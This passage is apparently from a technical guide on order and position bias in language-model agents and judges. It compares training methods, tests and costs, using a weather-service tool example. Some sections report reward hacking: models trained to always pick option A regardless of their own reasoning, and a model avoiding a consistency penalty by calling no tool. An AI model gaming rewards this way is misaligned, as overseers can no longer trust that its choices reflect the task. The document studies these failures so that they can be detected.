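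Comparing across orders matters most for a strongly biased model. Suppose a model always picks the first option, so all its responses are right under one order and wrong under the other. Ordinary GRPO does not change such a model. PA-GRPO gives the right responses a reward of 0 and the wrong ones −2, which produces advantages of 1 and −1. These push the model away from the first option when that option is wrong.

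The agreement reward can also weaken the incentive to answer correctly. Suppose there are two options and the model is right with probability q under the other order. A right answer then earns 1 + (2q − 1) = 2q on average and a wrong one earns −2q, a difference of 4q. The difference is 2 when only correctness is rewarded, so the agreement reward strengthens the incentive only if q is above 1/2. If the model is always wrong under the other order, right and wrong answers earn the same.

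Doubling the weight on agreement changes the difference to 8q − 2. This is negative when q is below a quarter, so training would then favour wrong answers. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tried three weights with Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, where the model judges pairs of chatbot answers. As the weight rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2, consistency rose from 86.4% to 88.0% to 88.6%, and accuracy fell from 78.0% to 77.6% to 76.5%. These changes are small but in the expected direction.

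When options are interchangeable, an agreement reward can also teach the agent to always choose the same one. If five weather services are equally good, calling any of them earns the same correctness reward. Only the agreement reward then depends on how the agent chooses, and the agent can maximise it by calling the same service every time. An owner who wants to spread the calls evenly needs to have the service picked at random instead.

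### How much the training adds

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench. As before, a pair counts toward consistency or consistent accuracy only if the verdict is the same in both orders.

| Correction | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 59.6 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| CalibraEval | 62.3 | 42.1 | 33.4 |
| PriDe | 65.6 | 46.2 | 38.9 |
| UniBias | 68.5 | 59.4 | 48.2 |
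| Reasoning alone | 68.7 | 68.2 | 58.0 |
| GRPO | 75.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 |
| PIF | 76.1 | 84.6 | 70.4 |
| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 75.1 | 85.5 | 69.3 |
| PA-GRPO, with reasoning | 77.6 | 88.0 | 71.7 |

PriDe divides out an estimated preference for certain option labels, and CalibraEval learns a similar adjustment from examples without marked answers. UniBias switches off the parts of the network that seem to contribute to the bias. PIF is supervised fine-tuning that also uses wrong options paired with each label.

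The headline increase in consistency, from 25.2% to 88.0%, combines two changes, because the untrained model answers directly while the trained one reasons first. Reasoning alone raises consistency to 68.2%, which accounts for more than two thirds of the total gain. For an agent that already reasons before it acts, training adds about 20 points. The training also carries over to direct answers, raising their consistency to 85.5%, so it could suit a developer who wants to avoid paying for reasoning on every call.

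Ordinary GRPO accounts for much of the remaining gain, reaching 80.6% consistency on its own. Adding only the agreement reward raised consistency to 83.1%, adding only the comparison across orders raised it to 84.2%, and adding both raised it to 88.0%. PIF came close without reinforcement learning, but on PreferenceBench, another set of judging tasks, its consistency was only 37.1%, compared with 85.1% for GRPO and 87.2% for PA-GRPO.

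The gain over ordinary GRPO was smaller in models that were more consistent to begin with. The table gives consistency on MT-Bench.

| Model | Untrained, direct answer | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 |

The agreement reward will therefore probably help a strong current model less than the Llama result suggests, though none of these models is close to the current frontier.

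Subtracting consistent accuracy from consistency gives the share of pairs on which the model is wrong in both orders. For Llama on MT-Bench, the share was 15.2% after GRPO and 16.3% after PA-GRPO, so most of the extra agreement was on right answers. On RewardBench, a larger set of comparisons, consistency rose by 5.8 points but consistent accuracy rose by only 0.8, so most of the extra agreement was on wrong answers. Chu and colleagues found the same fault in fine-tuning on reordered copies. On the other two judging benchmarks, PA-GRPO was consistently wrong slightly less often than GRPO.

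Zheng, Yuan and colleagues obtained these results with LoRA adapters, which Schmied and colleagues had found too weak for their bandit agents. Learning to choose the same option in any order may require a smaller change to the model than learning to explore.

### Why ordinary GRPO helped in one study and not the other

Chu and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO slightly reduced the consistency rate of Llama-3.2-3B, from 89.0% to 88.2% on SQuAD v2 and from 56.8% to 55.7% on GSM8K. They conclude that traditional reinforcement learning cannot make a model more stable. The PA-GRPO results contradict this as a general claim, even after allowing for the effect of reasoning.

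The choice of training questions probably explains much of the difference. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues kept only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer when the order changed. The model is wrong on such a question in at least one order, so rewarding right answers also rewards ignoring order. Chu and colleagues sampled their questions without this filter. The model would have given the same answer to many of these questions in most orders, and it learns little about order from such questions.

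How well this training works may also depend on the kind of order effect. A judge model that prefers whichever answer comes first has one consistent bias, and it gains no extra reward from that bias when the training data includes both orders. Reordering the solved examples before a maths problem could disrupt the model's calculation differently each time, which would leave no simple bias for the reward to correct.

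DGAO with α = 0 is close to GRPO, except that each group holds eight orders of a question instead of eight answers to one prompt. Its accuracy on SQuAD v2 was 75.4%, the same as full DGAO's and 2.3 points above ordinary GRPO's. DGAO's lead in accuracy therefore comes from mixing orders within a group or from the supervised first stage, and the between-group term contributed almost nothing.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *J1*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to judge pairs of answers, using reinforcement learning against position bias a year before Chu and colleagues described DGAO as the first method to do so. They trained one version on 22,000 pairs, each in a single random order, and another on each pair in both orders. They also trained a third version on both orders, but rewarded it only when it judged both correctly. Unlike PA-GRPO's reward,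 this one never gives points for choosing the same wrong answer in both orders.

| Judge | Verdict changes, PPE | Right in both orders, PPE | Verdict changes, JudgeBench | Right in both orders, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.1 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 32.3 |
| GRPO, one random order | 36.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 36.6 |
| GRPO, both orders | 36.8 | 39.1 | 27.7 | 42.0 |
| GRPO, rewarded only if right in both | 28.7 | 43.9 | 26.0 | 45.4 |

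PPE has 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, and JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs. On both, ordinary GRPO with random orders reduced the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were reordered. On PPE, showing the judge both orders added little until the reward depended on both. Even with this stricter reward, the judge did not become neutral. On JudgeBench, it was 25 points more accurate in one order before training and 12 points more accurate in the opposite order afterward.

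In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge that initially favoured the second answer moved towards choosing each position half the time during reinforcement learning. The split kept varying from batch to batch until the researchers added a weighting against position bias. This evidence is incomplete because a judge can choose each position half the time and still often change its choice when the answers are swapped. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges trained on randomly ordered pairs stayed stable when the researchers swapped the answers. Another trained judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other on one benchmark, so reinforcement learning does not guarantee stability by itself.

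### Scoring each option separately

A model that never sees the options together cannot favour the first one. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this approach by having a judge model score each answer separately from 0 to 10. The answer with the higher score wins, but ties remain a problem.

| Judge that scores answers separately | Ties, PPE | Right answer scored higher, PPE | Ties, JudgeBench | Right answer scored higher, JudgeBench |
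|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.1 | 42.9 | 26.9 | 46.3 |
| Trained with GRPO | 9.4 | 53.8 | 8.0 | 57.7 |

Without any training, separate scoring did about as well as the best same-size judge that the researchers had trained to compare pairs. It picked the right answer 42.9% of the time on PPE and 46.3% on JudgeBench, while the trained judge was right in both orders 43.9% and 45.4% of the time. Training the model to score answers separately added about 11 points. So a developer should try scoring each weather service in its own call before training a model to compare them, and let the program break ties at random.

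Order-invariant architectures achieve a similar result in a single call. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes InvariRank, which ranks 25 films or books for a user with two changes to the model. The first stops each candidate's text from drawing on the others', so that it can use only the instructions and the user's history. The second numbers the positions in every candidate as if it came immediately after that shared text. Each candidate then gets the same score wherever it appears in the list.

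Bito and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning that used the same training objective. Kendall's tau measures how well the model's rankings agree when the same items are presented in different orders, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The quality score, nDCG@10, is higher when the items the user liked are near the top of the ranking. The results are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

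| Method | Tau, films | Quality, films | Tau, books | Quality, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.536 | 0.238 | 0.598 | 0.154 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.411 |
| InvariRank | 0.988 | 0.817 | 0.983 | 0.387 |

InvariRank made the rankings almost independent of order but slightly worse. Most of the stability came from separating the candidates, which alone gave a tau of 0.919 on films. Separation may also explain the small loss of quality, because the model can no longer compare candidates as it reads them. Losing that comparison matters little when each option can be judged alone, such as whether a weather service covers Martinique, but more when an option's value depends on the others, such as when an agent needs a second service that does not rely on the same data as the first. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

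### Evidence from tool-calling agents

The experiments so far in this section cover question answering, judging, using retrieved documents and ranking. None of them has an agent act, see the result and choose again, so they do not show whether training for stable answers improves a multi-step agent.

In the closest test, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi trained small Qwen models to call tools (*One Task, Many Interfaces*, 2026). They showed the model the same request with two tool lists. The first used neutral codes as names. The second had new codes in a shuffled order, plus a worse copy of each tool, such as one described as deprecated. Training rewarded correct calls as usual, but also penalised any difference between the probabilities the model gave to equivalent tools in the two lists.

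The researchers tested the models on 2,501 requests, most of which needed a single call. They added a costlier or slower equivalent of the right tool, and the request asked for the cheaper or faster one. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-3B's calls that were correct when each of the two tools came first.

| Training | Right tool first | Costlier or slower tool first |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 59.7 | 32.4 |
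| One extra tool, no shuffling | 72.0 | 16.1 |
| Shuffled tools | 37.0 | 58.1 |
| Shuffled tools and worse copies | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| The same, with the consistency penalty | 60.5 | 46.9 |

Training with one extra tool and no shuffling taught the model to rely on position. The consistency penalty did not prevent this, with corresponding scores of 70.8% and 16.5%. Shuffling alone reversed the preference instead of removing it. Training with the worse copies helped most, probably because the model could tell them from the originals only by reading the descriptions. Adding the penalty to that version raised average accuracy by about 2 points but did not narrow the gap between the two orders. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance.

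A model can partly avoid the penalty by calling no tool under either list. Qwen3.5-4B trained with the penalty called no tool on 388 more of the 30,012 test items than a model trained on task reward alone. A developer who trains for consistency should therefore count missing calls as well as changed ones.

The method brought no clear gain on longer tasks. Tajdini and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer over several turns. On the retail tasks with the original tools, the model scored 57.3 after their training and 66.7 after training on task reward alone. Their training also led to lower scores than task reward alone with all three kinds of altered tool list. The version trained on varied lists without the penalty scored 58.1, so the penalty is probably not the main cause of the lower scores. Both lower-scoring models used neutral codes, which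 may have removed useful information from the tools' names.

A supervised version of the method helped a multi-step shopping agent, AgentLM-7B, when its actions were renamed. Changing "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut the original agent's score from 78.9 to 5.5, while the retrained agent scored 76.0 with the new names. When the researchers swapped the names, so that each suggested the other action, both agents scored zero. These tests changed only the action names, so they provide no evidence about order.

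## Checking that the correction holds

A correction can work on the requests, option orders and tool names used to develop it but fail on others. This can happen with prompts as well as trained models, since a developer who tries twenty wordings and keeps the best has fitted the prompt to the requests used to compare them. The developer should set some requests aside at the start and later run every test on them with and without the correction. The tests below need only the agent's choices, so they work for both prompt changes and training.

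| Test | What the developer changes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen orders | Uses orders that played no part in building the correction | The agent changes its choice more often than under familiar orders |
| Unseen labels | Gives the tools new codes, and moves codes and positions separately | Choices follow a code or a position, or accuracy drops |
| More options | Lists 20 or 50 services instead of five | Choices pile up in one part of the list |
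| Longer histories | Adds earlier calls to one service | That service gets more calls without being better |
| Other tasks | Sends requests of a different kind | The old bias returns, or a new one appears |
| Task performance | Nothing | The success rate falls, or the agent makes the same wrong choice in every order |

### Unseen orders and labels

A developer who trained on the five rotations of the service list can test on the other 115 orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on PA-GRPO, their method of rewarding agreement between orders. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on five orders of four-option questions and tested it on all 24. The most common answer to a school science question came up in 92.9% of orders on average, compared with 84.2% for the untrained model with reasoning. If the untrained model's disagreements were spread evenly over the orders, fixing the five trained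 orders completely would have added only about 3 points, so most of the gain came from orders the model had not seen in training.

In that test, as in training, the first option was always A, so moving an option also changed its label. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues then separated the two changes. In the label test, the options stay in place and only the letters move. In the order test, the options move but keep their letters, so a prompt may list B before A. The table gives the trained model's consistency, in percent, when it judges pairs of answers.

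| Benchmark | Only labels change | Only order changes | Both change, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 79.0 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| MT-Bench | 92.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8 | 66.9 | 87.2 |

On JudgeBench, training corrected only part of the bias. The trained model usually keeps its verdict when only the letters change, but it does so in only 45.5% of pairs when only the order changes. A judge choosing at random would keep its verdict 50% of the time, which suggests that position still influences the model. A developer could not have told from the combined figure of 58.3% which of the two biases remained.

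On PreferenceBench, the model is consistent in the format it trained on but much less consistent in either separated test, where its accuracy drops from 86% to about 75%. Both separated tests include prompts that list B before A, which never happened in training, so the model may have learned to ignore order only in the layout it trained on. The researchers did not run the separated tests on the untrained model, so it is unclear how much the training improved each part.

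They also tested a rewritten prompt. On MT-Bench, the accuracy gap between the two labels was 36.4 points before training, 1.9 after it, and 2.5 with the new prompt. This is encouraging, but the new prompt also told the judge to ignore order and labels, so it was not a neutral rewording.

For the weather agent, a developer could replace the codes with new ones, and then swap the codes of two services between runs. The second test is harder. The shopping agent that Tajdini and colleagues trained could handle new names for its actions, but scored zero when the names of two actions were swapped.

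### More options than in training

Chu and colleagues trained their models on prompts with five documents, then tested them on prompts with up to 64. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with DGAO for Llama-3.2-3B on SQuAD v2. It uses Chu and colleagues' consistency rate, which is more lenient than requiring the same answer in every order.

| Documents | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DGAO | Consistency rate, ordinary | Consistency rate, DGAO |
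|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| 32 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| 64 | 49.3 | 52.8 | 67.5 | 68.3 |

With 64 documents, the DGAO model still beat the uncorrected model, but it was far less stable than the uncorrected model had been with five. A developer who checks only whether the corrected agent still beats the uncorrected one would therefore miss that it has become unreliable. Supervised training on reordered copies did not even beat the uncorrected model at 64 documents, where its accuracy was 25.0%.

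On the film-review task, doubling the number of solved examples to 32 cut DGAO's consistency rate from 99.1% to 70.8%. Randomly guessing between two answers would give a similar rate, 64%, over eight orders.

Strong models also become less accurate as the list of options grows. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, GPT-5.4 picked the right diagnosis 98.5% of the time from five options, 77.5% from 160 and 49.0% from 640. With 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B took 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. Longer text explains only part of the decline. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered Llama's accuracy on the diagnosis task by at most 8.5 points.

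If a corrected agent fails this test, the program can split the list into small groups, have the agent pick one option from each, and repeat with the chosen options. This raised Llama's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options. Combining answers from several shuffled orders raised it by about as much.

### Longer histories and several turns

A test that starts every request with an empty history cannot detect a bias that comes from the agent's own earlier choices. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, a 2026 ICML paper, introduces TBMT, a benchmark for this bias. Agents tended to reuse a tool they had already chosen, even after other exchanges with the user, and sometimes did so when the tool was wrong for the new request.

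Pooling calls from many conversations can hide this bias. Suppose an agent picks one of five equivalent weather services at random at the start of each conversation and then calls it every time. Over many conversations, each service gets a fifth of the calls, so the pooled data show no bias. The developer should also measure how often the agent repeats its previous choice, which is 100% of the time here, compared with 20% for an agent that picked a service at random for every call.

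Reusing a service that has just worked is often sensible, because it will probably work again. The test therefore needs requests for which reuse is a mistake. For example, the user could ask about Paris and then about Nairobi, which the service used for Paris does not cover.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of a history's content from the effect of having any history at all. It compares an agent with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflect a particular bias, and counts only the shift beyond what the neutral memories cause. For the weather agent, the three histories could be an empty one, one with ten calls to unrelated tools, and one with ten calls to a single weather service that gave middling results. The correction fails if that service's share of calls rises more after the third history than after the second.

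TBFAIR, the ICML paper's remedy, identifies the neurons that contribute to the biased choices and perturbs them. According to the paper, this significantly reduces the bias while altering only a small fraction of the neurons, and the model still makes valid tool calls. The method requires access to the model's internals. A developer without that access could filter the tools and draw one at random at every turn, since neither step depends on earlier choices.

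A correction can fail on tasks that take several steps. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) describes a selector that uses the model's attention to the tools to help choose among them. On simulated airline customer service with 14 tools, the selector made results 27 points worse, even though the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps. A real agent would also have to recover from its own mistakes.

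### Stable but wrong

To detect a model that has become consistent by settling on wrong answers, Chu and colleagues use the overconfidence rate:

overconfidence rate = average over questions of (orders giving the most common wrong answer / all orders)

A model that gives one wrong answer in all eight orders scores 100% on both consistency and overconfidence. In an example from Chu and colleagues, a pet shop has three cages of ten hamsters and three cages of five guinea pigs. A model trained on reordered copies got the total number of animals wrong in every order, while a DGAO model got it right in seven of eight. The DGAO model was clearly the better model, even though its consistency rate on that question was only 87.5%.

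The same pattern appears in the averages. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on the CM17K maths problems. The last column shows the proportion of wrong answers that repeat the question's most common mistake, calculated as the overconfidence rate divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency rate | Overconfidence rate | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
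| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.3 | 78.0 | 51.2 | 71 |
| Reordered copies | 18.8 | 83.2 | 64.9 | 80 |
| DGAO | 29.4 | 77.2 | 47.0 | 67 |

A developer who looked only at consistency would choose the model trained on reordered copies, which is the least accurate of the three. Its errors varied less between orders than those of the other two. DGAO does not always make errors less repetitive. On SearchQA, the proportion of repeated errors for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 63% after ordinary fine-tuning to 68% after DGAO, although its overconfidence rate fell slightly because it made fewer errors.

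Repeated errors are a practical problem because voting over several orders cannot catch them. The overconfidence rate is less useful when there are only two possible answers, because all wrong answers to a request are then the same and the rate nearly equals the error rate. For pairs, the share of requests that the agent gets wrong in both orders is more informative.

To apply this to the weather agent, the developer needs requests with a known best service. They should count how often the agent calls the same inferior service under every order, and how often it calls no service at all.

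### Other tasks

Chu and colleagues also tested whether stability carries over to new tasks. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DGAO on SQuAD v2 and CM17K, then compared it on SST2, SearchQA and GSM8K with models that had ordinary fine-tuning on those test tasks. Because the DGAO models had not been trained on the test tasks, the researchers compared the consistency rate divided by accuracy. They concluded that order stability generalises.

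This ratio is a poor measure because it rises when accuracy falls. When Llama is trained and tested on SearchQA, its ratio is 1.38 after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.53 after training on reordered copies and 1.36 after DGAO. By this measure, training on reordered copies, which Chu and colleagues criticise, did best, and their own method, DGAO, did worst. Their transfer result is therefore weak evidence that the correction carries over to a new task. It would be better to compare the same model on the new task before and after the correction, and to report consistency and accuracy separately.

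### How training can add a bias

Reinforcement learning can teach a position bias even when every reward is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into four-option questions and always put the right answer at A, so choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem. They trained models from three families with GRPO and tested them with shuffled options. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Some larger Qwen2.5 models learned to solve the problems anyway.

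Some of the biased models still worked out the right number and then chose A. A language-model judge found such cases in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which compared only the final number in the reasoning, found them in 19% and 0% of answers, respectively. Training had in effect created a knowing–doing gap, so comparing a trained agent's reasoning with its actions is worthwhile.

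The bias also spread to questions outside the training task. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 27% of the time after training on shuffled options and 77% after training on problems where A was always right. Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps on maths problems with shuffled options. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Fifty questions is a small test, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues warn that a model can look repaired on its training task while still biased elsewhere.

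Their set-up was extreme, but a milder version can arise by accident, for instance if a developer's training data usually lists the most reliable service first. Developers can detect this by counting how often the best tool appears in each position before training, and can fix it by shuffling the list.

The reward is a second route. When a task has no measurable result, developers often use a reward model, a separate network that has learned to score responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for position bias. Each prompt contained a question with four options, and each response named one option. The researchers moved the correct option through the four positions and counted how often the reward model scored the correct response highest. The table gives the standard deviation of this accuracy across the positions, in percentage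 points, before and after a repair.

| Reward model | School maths, before | School maths, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, favoured the last option, and the other four favoured the first over the last. Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time and had almost no position bias on general knowledge. But when the options for maths questions appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, its accuracy differed by 24 points between the first and last positions. A developer should test a reward model on the task it will score.

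The repair removes position information from the reward model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers h, just before the model turns it into a score. It works as follows:

1. Collect responses that choose an option in a given position, and others that choose an option elsewhere.
2. Average the internal states of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents the position.
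3. For every new response, subtract the part of the state that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

For four positions, the researchers compute four directions, make them perpendicular to each other and remove them all. After this, the score can no longer depend on anything along those directions.

The repair worked very well for DeBERTa and modestly or not at all for the other models, perhaps because they represent position in a more complicated way. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because it is within a five-point margin. That margin is generous, since it roughly equals the gap between the first and fifth models in the ranking.

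Fein and colleagues did not train an agent with these reward models, so they did not test whether the bias passes on. Theory predicts that it does. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses how errors in a reward model reach the model it trains, in the ideal case where training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drift from the original model. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy is

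P_new(action) ∝ P_old(action) · exp(reward / λ)

An undeserved bonus of δ for the first option therefore multiplies its odds by exp(δ/λ). With δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so an agent that split its calls evenly between two equally good services would call the first one 88% of the time. Real training does not fully reach this ideal, so the actual shift also depends on the model and the training procedure. The prediction is plausible because the models in Mishra and colleagues' experiment readily learned to choose by position when position predicted reward.

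### When to test again

The developer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and on a schedule in between, because Besbes and colleagues saw one model's position bias grow while its name stayed the same. A new version may also prefer different tools. A developer who trained an adapter for the old version has to train a new one and test it from the beginning.

A new tool list or a new description for an existing tool is another reason to retest. Descriptions influenced tool choice most in the tests by Blankenstein and colleagues, so a provider can undo a correction by rewriting its tool's description, even if the developer changes nothing. The program could store a copy of each description and start the tests when one changes.

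The correction also needs retesting when the prompt changes, even if the edit seems unrelated to the choice of tool, and when the agent receives a new kind of request. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. The models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

One run may not be enough. In the same data, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run of a test and 49% in another run on the same day. Newer models may vary less, but to find out, a developer has to run the test at least twice before changing anything. Sampling error adds further variation. With 500 requests, a consistency of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 points either way, so a drop to 78% after an update is no reason to retrain.

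## What each correction costs

Every correction has costs for set-up, for each decision the agent makes, and for upkeep when the model or tools change. Prompt-level corrections are cheap to set up, so most of their cost comes from using them on each decision. Training is expensive at the start and again whenever the developer replaces the model.

| Correction | Set-up | Each decision | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
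| Rewording the prompt | A few hours of writing | A few extra tokens | Retest, and perhaps rewrite, after a model update |
| Random order | One line of code | No extra call, but perhaps a lost discount on input | Almost none |
| Vote over k orders | Code to combine the answers | k calls instead of one | Almost none |
| Longer reasoning | A changed setting | Hundreds or thousands of extra tokens and a longer wait | Retest after a model update |
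| Supervised fine-tuning | Example decisions, a training run, specialist skills | One call, plus hosting | A new run for each new model |
| Reinforcement learning | A scoring program, a simulator or live tools, a longer run, specialist skills | One call, plus hosting | A new run for each new model |

Testing adds to the set-up cost of all six corrections. Suppose a developer tests a new wording on 500 requests, with the options in five different orders, and runs the test twice. At $0.01 a call, the 5,000 calls cost $50, and comparing 20 wordings costs $1,000. Tests can usually wait, so the developer can run them through OpenAI's Batch or Flex service, which costs half the normal rate per token according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*.

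### Random order and prompt caching

Shuffling the tools can multiply the price of the input because it interferes with prompt caching. Providers save the work a model has done on the start of a prompt, and charge less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI puts the tool definitions near the top of the prompt, ahead of the developer's instructions and the conversation, so a new tool order prevents reuse of nearly everything. *Prompt Caching 201* lists tool reordering among the changes that break the cache. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* states that modifying the tool definitions invalidates the cached tools, instructions and messages.

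In December 2026, OpenAI charged 1.25 times the ordinary input price to save text for at least 30 minutes on GPT-5.6 and later models. Reading the saved text cost 0.1 times the ordinary price on most of these models and 0.05 times on GPT-6.2 Astra and three others. The table shows the cost of ten requests with the same tools and instructions, as a multiple of the ordinary price of processing that shared text once.

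| Tool order | Saved text at 0.1 | Saved text at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Same order every time | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| New order every time, caching off | 10 | 10 |
| New order every time, caching on | 12.5 | 12.5 |

OpenAI turns caching on by default, so a developer who starts shuffling without changing the settings could pay about six to seven times as much for this part of the input. The last row is the most expensive case because the developer keeps paying to cache text that no later request reuses. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives similar rates for models up to Claude Opus 4.1. Groq, another company that hosts models, takes 50% off cached input and charges nothing to cache it, so shuffling can at most double the input price there.

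A developer can keep most of the discount by using only a few orders, each with its own saved copy of the shared text. For 1,000 requests within the storage period, one fixed order costs 101 times as much as processing the shared text once. Using the five rotations of the weather list costs 106 times as much, and using all 120 possible orders costs 238 times as much. On OpenAI's newer models, the developer also has to mark where the shared text ends, because the automatic setting may save only a longer section that includes the user's question.

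The agent's history comes after the tool list, so reordering the tools during a run means processing the history again. The developer can avoid this by choosing a random order at the start of each run and keeping it, but any bias from that order then lasts for the whole run. The developer could also define a single weather tool whose argument names the service, and put the shuffled list of services in the latest message. Only the list would then need fresh processing, but the developer would have to test how the new layout affects the agent's choices.

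Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering the tools and drawing one at random, which works well with caching. The program can leave the full tool list in the prompt and permit only the tool it drew with OpenAI's allowed_tools setting, which is not part of the cached text. On Claude, changing the comparable setting discards the cached messages but keeps the cached tools and instructions. The filter still needs its own call to a small model.

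Caching also shortens the wait before a reply begins. In 2,300 runs described in *Prompt Caching 201*, replies to cached prompts began 7% sooner when the prompt had 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner when it had more than 150,000. Breaking the cache therefore hardly slows a short request but can noticeably slow an agent with a long history.

### Extra calls and longer reasoning

The program can send the five calls of a vote at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one. The developer still pays for five replies, but caching can make the input cheap. If each rotation is already cached, reading the shared text in all five calls costs 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 times the price of processing it once, compared with 1.25 times for a single call in a new order.

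Each additional option order takes the same amount of compute but improves accuracy less than the one before. Khan and colleagues averaged probabilities across orders and found that Qwen3-0.6B with 6-bit weights reached 51.2% accuracy with one order, 53.6% with two, 54.9% with three and 55.9% with four. If only text replies are available, two orders that give different answers result in a tie.

A vote could use fewer model calls by starting with two option orders and trying three more only when the first two disagree. If two orders disagree 28% of the time, as Khan and colleagues found for Qwen3-1.7B, the average is 2 + 0.28 × 3 = 2.84 calls per decision instead of five. When the first two disagree, the decision would take about twice as long, because the extra calls start only after the first two finish.

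Longer reasoning makes each run more expensive and slower. Schmied and colleagues calculate that an agent writing 500 tokens at each of 50 steps produces 25,000 tokens per run. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, that costs 25 cents a run, or half a cent a decision. The delay may matter more than the money. The model generates tokens one at a time, so at 100 tokens per second it would spend more than four minutes of each run writing.

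Raising the reasoning effort only for difficult decisions saves tokens but can invalidate the cache. Anthropic warns that changing the thinking settings always invalidates cached messages. On supported OpenAI models, the developer can instead add the new effort level to the end of the conversation, so the earlier text can still be reused from the cache.

### What a training run uses

Schmied and colleagues trained their bandit agents on a server with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, even though the models were small. Each of the 30,000 updates used 128 decisions, for a total of 3.84 million. With up to 256 tokens per decision, the agent could generate almost a billion tokens during training, or twice as many with a 512-token limit. Generating this text can take up most of the training time.

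GRPO would cost more in this setting. With eight attempts at every step, the 25,000 tokens in a 50-step run become 200,000.

The simulated buttons responded instantly and for free, but a real weather service would not. At an assumed $0.001 per request, 3.84 million requests cost $3,840. If each request takes one second and 16 run at a time, they take nearly three days. A developer would therefore want a simulator or a set of recorded responses, either of which takes work to build.

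Training a model to give the same answer whatever the order of the options multiplies the number of responses by the number of orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues needed 40 responses per question with five orders, and 192 with all 24 orders of four options. On TinyMMLU, a small exam benchmark, using all 24 orders raised the share of questions whose most common answer was right only from 75% to 77%, which they judged too little to justify the extra computation. They also averaged their results over three training runs, and a developer who repeats training to check its reliability needs more computation for each run.

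The effort needed to collect data depends on who or what supplies the good decisions. Schmied and colleagues obtained 1.6 million examples with almost no effort because their expert was a short algorithm. If a person chooses the right service for 2,000 requests and spends two minutes on each, the work takes about 67 hours.

For reinforcement learning, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, far fewer than the research experiments used. It also advises that the model should sometimes succeed before training and that lucky guesses should rarely earn a reward. But lucky guesses are common in tool choice. With one correct tool among five, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so the developer needs more samples to distinguish good reasoning from luck.

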